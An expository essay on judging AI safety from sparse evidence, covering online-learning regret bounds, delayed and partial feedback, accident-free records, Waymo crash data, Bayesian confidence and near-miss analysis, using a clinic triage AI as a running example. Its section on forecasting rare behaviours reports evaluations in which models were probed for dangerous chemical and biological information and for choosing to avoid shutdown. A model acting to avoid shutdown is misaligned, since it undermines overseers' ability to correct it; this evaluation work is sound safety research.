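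In *Hume's Problem Solved* (2019), Gerhard Schurz applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. He advises keeping a record of how well each available method has predicted, and giving more weight to the more successful ones. If a fortune-teller did better than the scientists for long enough, a person following this advice would listen mostly to the fortune-teller. Schurz argues that in the long run such a person will do about as well as the best available method, whatever the world is like. Scientific methods have done best so far, so we have a reason to rely on them that doesn't assume induction from the start.

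This improves on Reichenbach because it rests on theorems that limit how far a person can fall behind the best method within a given number of predictions. It is also subject to their conditions, which include a finite list of methods and a score for each method after every round.

### Repeated choice with full feedback

One procedure with such a guarantee is the Hedge algorithm. Suppose a network has $K$ policies and uses one in each of $T$ rounds. Let $\ell_{k,t}$ be the loss from policy $k$ in round $t$, between 0 and 1. With full feedback, the network learns after each round what every policy would have lost, including those it did not use. Hedge starts with equal weights and then picks policy $k$ in round $t+1$ with probability

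$$w_{k,t+1} = \frac{e^{-\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_{k,s}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{-\eta \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ell_{j,s}}}.$$

The number $\eta$ controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. The regret is the expected total loss minus the total loss of the single best policy on the list. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's textbook *Prediction Learning and Games* (2006) includes a proof that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\ln K}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

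If $\eta$ is too small, the network is slow to abandon bad policies, and the first term is large. If $\eta$ is too large, it overreacts to chance results, and the second term is large. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln K / T}$, which gives

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{\frac{T \ln K}{2}}.$$

Suppose the clinics have ten versions of a program that sorts forwarded messages into those a doctor should read first and those that can wait. Doctors read every message anyway, so the network later learns which versions sorted each one correctly. Over 10,000 messages, Hedge makes on average at most 107 more mistakes than the best version, or 0.011 per message. A version that has made 100 more mistakes than another has only about 1.4% of the other's weight.

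The guarantee holds however the messages arise, even if an opponent who knows the algorithm picks them to make it fail. *On the optimality of the Hedge algorithm in the stochastic regime* (2018) notes that no algorithm can improve on the guarantee's rate of growth in the worst case.

But the best policy on the list may be bad. If the best of the ten versions gets 3,000 messages wrong, Hedge may get 3,107 wrong and still meet its guarantee. The guarantee also compares Hedge only with a single version used throughout. If one version is best in winter and another in summer, switching between them might do much better than either. *Modifying Squint for Prediction with Expert Advice in a Changing Environment* (Neuteboom, 2020) describes a remedy that runs several copies of the algorithm with different starting dates, so that some of them use no data from last winter. By round 10,000 it needs only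 14 active copies.

Rare outcomes make the basic guarantee almost worthless. With a million messages and a loss of 1 for each serious harm, the limit on regret is 1,073 harms, although the old process led to only 10. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi have a better limit for cases where the best policy's total loss, $L^*$, is small and known in advance:

$$\text{regret} \le \sqrt{2L^* \ln K} + \ln K.$$

With $L^* = 10$ and ten policies, this is about 9. The network could then expect at most about 19 serious harms, a meaningful guarantee even though it is nearly twice the number under the best policy. To get this guarantee, the network would have to know for every message whether each of the ten policies would have led to serious harm. It sends each patient only one reply, so nine of those ten outcomes are counterfactual.

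### What delay does

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when results arrive late. Their method for the worst case is to run several copies of an ordinary learning algorithm. A copy that is waiting for the result of its last choice sits out until the result arrives, and another copy makes the next choice. If every result is $\tau$ rounds late, this takes $\tau + 1$ copies, each of which handles a fraction of the rounds without experiencing any delay. If the limit on regret without delay is $f(T)$, the limit with delay is

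$$(\tau+1)\, f\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau+1}\right).$$

Running $\tau+1$ copies of Hedge multiplies the limit on regret by $\sqrt{\tau+1}$. Suppose the clinics choose among ten policies every month for ten years, and judge each by its effects on health, which take a year to appear. They need 13 copies, each of which makes about nine choices in the decade. The limit on regret rises from about 12 to about 42, out of a possible 120. That is an average of 0.35 a month on a scale from 0 to 1, which would allow some very bad policies.

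Delay matters much less if the world is stable. When each month's results are independent draws from the same distribution, old results are as informative as new ones, and Joulani and colleagues show that delay increases regret only by an added term. This term is at most the sum, over the inferior policies, of each policy's monthly shortfall multiplied by the largest number of its results that were outstanding at once. If nine of the clinics' policies are each worse than the best by 0.05 a month, the delay adds at most about 5.

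The network therefore needs to judge whether this year's patients, messages and AI are much like last year's. A company that replaces its model every few months makes its environment less stable and learns less from results that arrive late. Joulani and colleagues proved that the multiplied penalty is unavoidable under full feedback but could not prove it for other cases, so better methods may exist for those.

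### When the signals cannot rank the policies

Bartók, Foster and colleagues (2013), in *Partial monitoring*, studied problems where the learner never sees its losses directly, even after a delay, and receives only signals that may or may not reveal them. The learner knows in advance what loss and signal each choice would produce in each circumstance, but not which circumstance it is in.

Suppose the clinics' AI can send either of two replies to a new kind of message. For each patient, one reply is harmful and the other is harmless, and the clinic network never learns what happened.

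| Reply sent | Loss if A is harmful | Loss if B is harmful | What the network sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | Nothing |
| B | 0 | 1 | Nothing |

This problem is hopeless. If the network tosses a coin for each of 10,000 patients, it will send about 5,000 harmful replies. If A was harmful every time, always sending B would have harmed nobody. No method can guarantee a regret below 5,000, because nothing the network sees depends on which reply is harmful.

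The mathematical test is whether some combination of the signals equals the difference between the losses. Reply A's losses minus reply B's are $(1, -1)$. The only signal, "nothing", occurs in both circumstances, so it is $(1, 1)$, and no multiple of $(1, 1)$ equals $(1, -1)$. If a doctor instead answers some of the messages, without causing harm, and records which reply would have been harmful, the two possible findings are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The first minus the second is $(1, -1)$.

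How fast the network can learn then depends on the cost of the doctor's time, measured on the same scale as the harm. Bartók and colleagues proved that in problems with finitely many choices and circumstances, the best achievable worst-case regret grows in one of four ways, all of which can occur in this example.

| Cost of a doctor's answer | Growth of regret | Size at $T$ = 10,000, leaving aside constants |
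|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Zero | 0 |
| 0.3 | $T^{1/2}$ | 100 |
| 0.6 | $T^{2/3}$ | 464 |
| No doctor available | $T$ | 10,000 |

If consulting the doctor carries no penalty, the network should always do so and has nothing to learn. With a penalty of 0.3, consulting the doctor is the best choice whenever the network has no evidence about which reply is safer, since guessing has an expected loss of 0.5. The network therefore gets information at no extra loss when it needs it most. With a penalty of 0.6, consulting the doctor is never the best choice for the current patient, so gathering information adds to the loss. If the network consults the doctor $m$ times, the added loss is proportional to $m$, and an error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ remains in each of the $T$ rounds. The total, $m + T/\sqrt{m}$, is smallest when $m$ is proportional to $T^{2/3}$.

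Bartók and colleagues did not classify some unusual problems against an opponent, such as those with duplicate choices. Lattimore and Szepesvári completed the classification in *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018).

The network is in the bottom row because no doctor reads 800,000 of its messages, and it can leave that row by having doctors read a sample of them. This is a strong reason to pay for inspection even when inspecting any single case looks wasteful. But doctors can judge whether a message was an emergency more easily than whether the patient would have done better with a different reply. When even doctors who see the full record can't agree on which outcome was better, as with the frail patient who died at home, there may be no affordable signal.

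### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Hedge's guarantee also assumes that a bad choice in one round does not affect the losses in later rounds. Suppose one policy has a fault that permanently destroys patients' trust, so that every later round has a loss of 1 whatever the network does. If the network tries that policy in round 50, it has a loss of 1 in each of the remaining 9,950 rounds, while another policy might have lost almost nothing.

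Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that this problem is hard to avoid for a very general learner. They consider an AI agent that is certain to end up acting as well as possible from wherever it then is, in any environment that a computer could simulate. Such an agent can never permanently give up on any course of action, because one more attempt might bring the highest possible reward forever. If some course of action has at least a small probability $\varepsilon$ of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With a 1% risk, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.7% after 500. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or no longer able to reach anything that could destroy it, which Cohen and colleagues regard as a severe loss of ability. (The proof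 assumes that near-maximal rewards forever are not really on offer.)

One of the three wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, so he had to accept that he might be missing out. Most people would make the same choice, and the theorem is best read as a reason to give up the guarantee. An agent that weighs the expected benefits of exploring against the dangers may sensibly stop exploring, and it will then never learn whether it was right.

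Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, replace the usual measure of regret. A low average is not enough when one failure is final. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe in each round, the chance of getting through 10,000 rounds is about 1 in 22,000. They multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe instead of adding up losses, and compare the agent with a mentor, such as a doctor, whom it can ask what to do:

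$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^{\text{mentor}} - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t^{\text{agent}}.$$

Here each $\mu_t$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in round $t$, given that none has happened yet. Plaut and colleagues prove that in general an agent must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. But if the mentor's policy is simple enough to learn, both the regret and the rate of asking can fall to zero over time. The agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations and otherwise follows what it has learned. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) applies the same idea to settings where actions affect later situations.

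This result depends on the assumption that an action that was safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The assumption is plausible for two messages about chest pain, if the system measures similarity well. The result also requires a mentor who acts safely, and nobody has the relevant experience with the failures people fear most from advanced AI. Cohen and colleagues point out that even a good mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to recognise the danger when someone else proposes it.

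Supporters of small trials can reply that whether a mistake is irreversible depends partly on preparation, such as keeping the old staff. This is a good reason to spend money on resilience before each extension of a trial, but it helps less with a step that can't be tried on a small scale. A developer can first offer a model through its own servers and watch how people use it, but it would learn little about what they would do with a copy whose safeguards they could remove.

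## Does an accident-free record show that accidents are unlikely?

The clinic network's pilot covered 20,000 messages without a serious harm. People on all five sides need to know how strong the evidence from such a record is. People who insist on measured outcomes have to say how long a clean record must be, and those who rely on a safety case or a staged trial will want to add the record to their other evidence. Statisticians can give a definite answer in simple cases, and self-driving cars now have a long enough record to compare with what statisticians expected.

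### The rule of three

Suppose each message has the same probability $p$ of leading to serious harm, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ messages in a row lead to none is $(1-p)^n$. We can then look for the value of $p$ at which such a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

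$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

By the rule of three, if nothing has gone wrong in $n$ trials, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about $3/n$. For the clinics' pilot, the limit is 3 in 20,000, or 15 in 100,000. That is fifteen times the old rate of 1 in 100,000 and would mean 150 serious harms a year instead of 10. To bring the limit down to the old rate, the network would need about 300,000 messages without a serious harm. It receives that many in about 16 weeks, but it would then have to wait another year for the effects on health to appear.

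The "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above $3/n$, a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the true rate is below $3/n$ is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the network had reason to believe before the pilot.

Failing the test is also only weak evidence that a system is dangerous, because a safe system can easily fail it. If the AI were exactly as safe as the old process, 300,000 messages would lead to three serious harms on average, and the AI would fail 95% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would have to be about thirteen times as safe as the old process. A single harm would raise the number of messages needed to pass from 300,000 to about 474,000.

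Two of the rule's assumptions matter a lot for AI. One is that someone notices every harm. If the network's records include only half of the harms, the pilot's limit doubles to 3 in 10,000. The other is that the rate of harm stays the same and the harms are independent. A hidden fault that will one day harm a thousand patients at once violates this assumption.

### Targets that are out of reach

Some industries aim for failure rates so low that no feasible test could confirm them. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered flight software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that rate, the software would fail about once in 10 billion hours. Waiting for one failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000. Testers could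 rarely afford more than ten copies, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

They also examined whether the trend of past repairs could shorten the test. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed its first six bugs. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs in total would bring the failure rate down to the target. But the last of these would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years on average. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about ultra-reliable software in the same year.

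Butler and Finelli found a partial exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use, which can sometimes be tested much faster. If a program receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, confirming the same target would take about 1.3 years. They doubted that this would help with flight control, where inputs arrive at least ten times a second. The exception fits the clinics' AI better, because it could probably answer 300,000 stored messages in a day. Fast testing can reveal a lot about what the AI writes, but someone has to mark the answers. The stored records only show what happened to patients after the old process's replies, so the effects of the AI's replies would remain unknown.

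### RAND's 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013, US road crashes caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than this. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

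Cars that sometimes kill people would need to drive much further.

| What the miles have to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if there are no events at all | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below human drivers', if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

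In the last row, the test has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and recommended simulation, pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

These figures depend on how much safer the cars are. Detecting a 5% improvement in the death rate would take 215 billion miles. But if the cars' death rate were 80% lower than that of human drivers, about 580 million miles would give an 87% chance of showing that they were safer. RAND's examples used a modest improvement, so they make the task look harder than it is for a very safe car.

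The main criticism is that the analysis ignores everything people know about a car before it reaches the road. Xingyu Zhao, Lorenzo Strigini and colleagues made this point in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). If the design and earlier tests already justify some confidence in the car, fewer miles may be enough. The criticism is fair if the mileages are treated as a general requirement, but it only helps developers who have good evidence of that kind.

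### What happened on the road

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They drove more than 90 million of those miles in the first half of that year, a distance that would have taken RAND's hypothetical fleet over four years. The company compares the number of crashes its cars have had with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

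| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |

Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large. RAND's pessimism about injuries mattered little in practice, because the fleet grew quickly and the cars were much more than 20% better.

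Waymo does not compare deaths separately, because they are still too rare for it to expect a statistically significant result from the miles it has driven. In the areas and years covered by a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles on ordinary roads. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six in 271.3 million miles. Suppose Waymo's cars had been in only two over that distance. Drivers no safer than average would have a count that low about one time in sixteen, so even a two-thirds reduction would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

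Counting deaths together with serious injuries keeps a car from looking safer just because it turns some serious injuries into deaths. But a small number of deaths of an unusual kind could still go unnoticed in the combined figure. Inferring that deaths have also fallen by 95% requires assuming that whatever prevents serious injuries prevents deaths about as well.

### An independent check

Waymo chose the methods behind its figures, so a study by IIHS that took a different approach is useful. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver. The researchers read reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

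Of the 159 crashes counted as reportable or possibly reportable, 64 involved driverless Waymo cars. That was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less common, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The results varied a lot between cities. The crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, although that figure is based on two crashes. None of the cars was in a fatal crash during those years, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance, so the absence of fatal crashes is very weak evidence.

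Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that deciding which crashes a reasonable person would report is subjective. They checked their judgments against signs of police involvement in the reports. Such signs appeared in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest. They took this to mean that they had probably counted too many Waymo crashes, which would make the cars look worse. The study is not entirely independent, though, because Waymo supplied the mileage data.

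No company other than Waymo publishes the mileage needed to compare its crash rate with that of human drivers, and American regulators require companies to report crashes but not miles. The researchers found 41 reportable or possibly reportable crashes involving Cruise's driverless cars, but could not calculate a crash rate. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, said that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but that the current data collection system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. A company with a poor record has less reason to volunteer its mileage, so Waymo's results are not a good guide to self-driving cars in general.

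### Unreported crashes and the choice of benchmark

Crash records are more complete for self-driving cars than for human drivers. Self-driving car companies have to report even minor crashes, and their cars' sensors detect them. American authorities estimate that people do not report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Counting only reported crashes would therefore make human drivers look safer than they are.

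Waymo corrects for crashes that people don't report by raising the human injury rate, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed the Waymo crashes that a person probably wouldn't have reported. Without Waymo's correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that cause serious injuries or set off airbags, so if people fail to report some of those, the company is probably understating the reductions.

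The location of the human drivers makes a bigger difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains part of this gap. Most of the rest is probably due to geography, since dense areas have more crashes and Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, while IIHS used the whole urban area. Waymo's method is fairer if the adjustment is accurate. Waymo estimates a 90% reduction in San Francisco, while IIHS estimates 76%.

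Both comparisons include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Including them is right for estimating how the number of crashes changes when robotaxis replace average driving, but it sets a low standard for judging whether a robotaxi drives as well as a careful person. Waymo has compared its software with a model of a sober, attentive driver, but the crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Comparable public data on taxi drivers don't exist either.

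Waymo describes a study of insurance claims, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. They had 90% fewer than people driving recent models, which tend to have better safety features, so newer cars alone explain little of the difference.

Another complication is that robotaxis often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues found nobody inside 31 of the 64 Waymo cars. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in injuries, because Waymo's airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes fell by about as much as injuries. Having fewer people at risk is also a real benefit per mile, but the benefit to a city would be smaller if empty robotaxis added to traffic.

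The clinics face the same choice. Their AI might cause less harm than the old process, with its delays and tired staff, but more than a good nurse who answered within the hour. If the network could afford enough such nurses, the comparison with them would matter for its decision.

### When the software changes

Waymo updated its software and hardware throughout the 271.3 million miles, so the record covers more than one version of its driver. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them among versions would leave too few crashes to compare. It relies on a safety case, not the pooled record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release. It uses the crash record to check whether its process for approving versions has worked.

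How well a record can test a single version depends on the outcome. Human drivers have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death, so by the rule of three a new version would need about 14 million miles without one to show that it was no worse. At the pace of early 2026, Waymo's whole fleet drove that far in about a month. For fatal crashes, using the human rate from IIHS, the figure is about 136 million miles, or nine months. (It is lower than RAND's 275 million because IIHS counted every vehicle in a fatal crash and looked only at ordinary roads in certain cities.)

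The clinics are worse off because, if the network replaces its AI every three months, each version answers or forwards only 250,000 messages. Showing that a version matches the old rate takes 300,000, so no version could complete the test, however safe it was. The network could pool the results from its versions, as Waymo does, and learn how well it usually chooses them. That would be some evidence about the next version, but it would help least if that version differed greatly from the earlier ones.

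### Adding a record to earlier evidence

Zhao, Strigini and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to combine a clean record with prior knowledge. An ordinary Bayesian analysis starts with a probability for every possible rate of harm, but people rarely have grounds for such detailed beliefs. The conservative version requires much less detail. Suppose the safety case for the clinics' AI justifies a confidence of $\theta$ that the rate of serious harm is at most $\varepsilon$. The network considers every set of starting probabilities consistent with this statement and uses the one that makes a clean record least reassuring.

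Let $p$ be the rate that the network must not exceed, where $p$ is greater than $\varepsilon$. In the least reassuring case, a system that is worse than $\varepsilon$ has a rate only just above $p$, because a slightly unacceptable system is the hardest to tell from a good one. A good system has a rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, because anything safer would have been more likely to produce a clean record. Bayes' theorem then gives the minimum confidence after $n$ messages without harm:

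$$P(\text{rate} \le p \mid n \text{ clean messages}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Suppose the network is 90% confident that the AI's rate is at most 1 in a million, a tenth of the old rate. After the pilot of 20,000 messages, it can be at least 91.5% confident that the AI is no worse than the old process, a gain of only 1.5 percentage points. To reach 95%, the network needs about 83,000 clean messages, far fewer than 300,000. But if its initial confidence was only 50%, it needs about 327,000, so a weak safety case doesn't reduce the number of messages needed.

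The method's caution is important. Suppose an analyst instead spread the remaining 10% of probability evenly over every rate up to 100%. Nearly all of it would fall on systems that would harm a large share of patients, which a short pilot easily rules out. The same 20,000 messages would then raise the network's confidence to more than 99.999%, mainly because the analyst's seemingly neutral choice assumed that an unsafe AI would very probably harm a large share of patients.

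Zhao, Strigini and others found a related problem when a new version replaces an old one. Even if everyone is sure that the new version is better, reusing the old version's starting probabilities can overstate its safety, because an improvement can make a clean record less informative. Suppose the old version had a 90% chance of a harm rate of 1 in a million and a 10% chance of 1 in 1,000. After 20,000 clean messages, the second possibility would be almost ruled out. Now suppose the new version is just as good in the first case, and in the second case has improved to 1 in 50,000. That is still twice the old process's rate, but much harder to detect. After the same clean pilot, the chance that the new version is too dangerous is about 7%.

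People who argue from design and people who want measured outcomes can use conservative Bayesian inference to combine their evidence, but they still need a basis for the initial 90%. The result is no more reliable than that figure. Engineers may be able to justify it for a simple alarm, but it is much harder to defend for a large language model, whose developers cannot fully explain its behaviour.

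### Forecasting failures from near the tail

In an accident-free pilot, all acceptable answers are recorded the same way, although some came much closer to failure than others. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same message may get a safe answer a thousand times and a dangerous one the next time. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use this randomness to predict failures that have not yet happened. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that the model will respond to it with a particular unwanted behaviour. They then study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of queries grows.

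Their method starts by converting a query's elicitation probability $p$ into a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$, which increases with $p$. Let $S(\psi)$ be the share of queries whose score is higher than $\psi$. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict things like the worst flood in a century, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

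$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b,$$

where $a$ is negative. This is the pattern in the upper tail of a Gumbel distribution, so the researchers call their approach the Gumbel-tail method. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a test and extend it.

Among $n$ queries, the worst will typically have a score that about 1 query in $n$ exceeds. Call this score $\psi_n$. Setting $S(\psi_n) = 1/n$ gives $-\ln n = a\psi_n + b$, and therefore

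$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}.$$

(The formula printed in the paper has the sign of $b$ reversed.) Converting the score back into a probability $p_n$ gives

$$-\ln p_n = e^{-\psi_n} = e^{b/a}\, n^{1/a}.$$

Because $a$ is negative, $-\ln p_n$ falls as a power of the number of queries, $n$. Suppose $a = -2$, so that it falls as $n^{-1/2}$, and the worst query in a test of 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, so $-\ln p_n$ is 13.8. In a test of 100,000 queries, $-\ln p_n$ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6. It is then 0.44, which means the worst query has an elicitation probability of about 65%.

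| Number of queries | $-\ln p$ for the worst query | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 | 1.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 25% |
| 100,000 | 0.44 | 65% |

A tester who sent each of the 100 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. Yet among 100,000 queries of the same kind, at least one would probably produce the behaviour more than half the time. This estimate depends heavily on the slope. If $-\ln p$ fell as $n^{-1/4}$ instead, the query most likely to produce the behaviour would do so about 9% of the time.

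A failure can also be likely across many queries even when each query is very unlikely to cause one. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 topics, they had a model write 100,000 queries. They used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual result. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the version of each from before safety training. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

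On average, the Gumbel-tail method's forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. With 1,000 test queries, the average error fell to a factor of about 20. These errors are large, but the quantities being forecast vary over many orders of magnitude. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance, and the Gumbel-tail method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

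Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller, more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and searched them for a telltale word. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

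The method also worked on questions without a hostile user. The researchers gave a model up to 100,000 sets of instructions, for roles such as medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was, for example, to avoid being shut down. Forecasts of the highest probability of choosing such an option were wrong by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act freely.

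The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Popular models receive billions of queries, and Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold at that scale, but they could not afford to run enough queries to check. A line through ten points can also be wrong if the test was too small to include the start of the true tail.

The method's most important assumption is that real use differs from the test only in having more queries of the same kind. But people who want dangerous information will change their approach when a request fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a model as it improves. The researchers suggest drawing test queries from past use and repeating the forecasts after release. This would help with gradual changes, but less with a new kind of attack. Someone also has to name the behaviour in advance, so the method can't forecast a failure nobody has thought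 to look for.

The clinic network could have doctors pick out the emergencies in the pilot and give each of those messages to the AI hundreds of times. If the AI forwarded most of them every time but told one patient to wait in 3% of attempts, the network would have found a risk that the accident-free record didn't show. It could then forecast how bad the worst case would be in a full year, which has 50 times as many messages. This would forecast the AI's mistakes, but the number of patients harmed would also depend on how many of them sought help anyway. A summer pilot would also be a poor guide to January, when thousands of patients write in about a cough and a few of them have pneumonia.

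## Do near misses and small incidents predict disasters?

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The clinics' accident-free pilot could have included one, such as a message about chest pain that sat unopened for six hours until the patient happened to phone. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they are attractive evidence when disasters are too rare to count, but they are also ambiguous. In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) pointed out that when an aircraft pilot avoids a collision, one person can take it as proof of the danger and another as proof that the danger doesn't matter.

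### Getting more out of one event

March and colleagues asked how organisations learn when they have few past events to learn from. One way is to study a single event in much more detail. The clinic network could spend a month on the chest-pain message, finding out how the AI classified it, why nobody opened it and what made the patient phone. Some of the causes, such as a queue that overflows on Mondays, would be things that happen every week.

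Another way is to imagine what could easily have happened instead, such as the patient waiting until the evening. March and colleagues suggest treating the actual result as one draw from a range of possible histories, and learning from the whole range. They also note that an organisation needs its members to agree on what an event meant, but they can agree on the wrong interpretation, and with only one event there may be no other evidence to correct them.

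American aviation has collected reports of near misses since the 1970s. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes a confidential NASA reporting system that gives pilots limited protection from penalties if they report their own unintentional violations. The system's analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulence behind Boeing 757s, even when following at the prescribed distance. These near misses predicted accidents, but the warning did not reach the right people at the Federal Aviation Administration, which took no corrective action until the turbulence had led to several.

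### Adding up the chances

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to quantify the risk from near misses in 1979, shortly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the process. Plants must report safety-related failures, and reviewers discard about 85% of the reports as unimportant. For the rest, an analyst can use a computer model of the plant, which works much like the clinics' fault tree. The analyst marks the equipment that failed as failed and leaves everything else at its usual probability of failing. The model then calculates the probability that the event would have led to reactor core damage. The NRC generally calls an event a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million.

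If event $i$ had a chance $p_i$ of becoming an accident, and the plants ran for $T$ years in total, the estimated accident rate is

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i.$$

The estimate is right on average if the probabilities are right and every accident would start with an event that somebody records.

Suppose the clinics try this for a year. Their queue fails 200 times, and in 20 of those cases the alarm fails too, so a message goes unopened until the next day. About 0.45% of forwarded messages are emergencies. If a day's delay would seriously harm a little over a fifth of those patients, each unopened message had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in serious harm. In the other 180 cases the alarm worked, but it could have failed, which it does once in 1,000 uses. The network also has one near miss of another kind, in which a tester happened to notice the evening before launch that an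 update would have made the AI treat all chest pain as routine. The network estimates a 1 in 10 chance that this would have seriously harmed someone.

| Event | Number in the year | Chance that each would have led to serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue failed, alarm worked | 180 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0002 |
| Queue and alarm both failed | 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Faulty update caught by luck | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |

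The sum is about 0.12, or one serious harm every eight years by these routes. A single event, the update, accounts for more than 80% of it. If the network had put the chance for the update at 1 in 100, the sum would have been 0.03, so the result depends mostly on one rather uncertain judgment.

The nuclear results are similar. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), American plants had 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, the fewest in any ten-year period since the programme began. Two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. That total shows no statistically significant trend, so the low count alone isn't good evidence that the plants were becoming safer.

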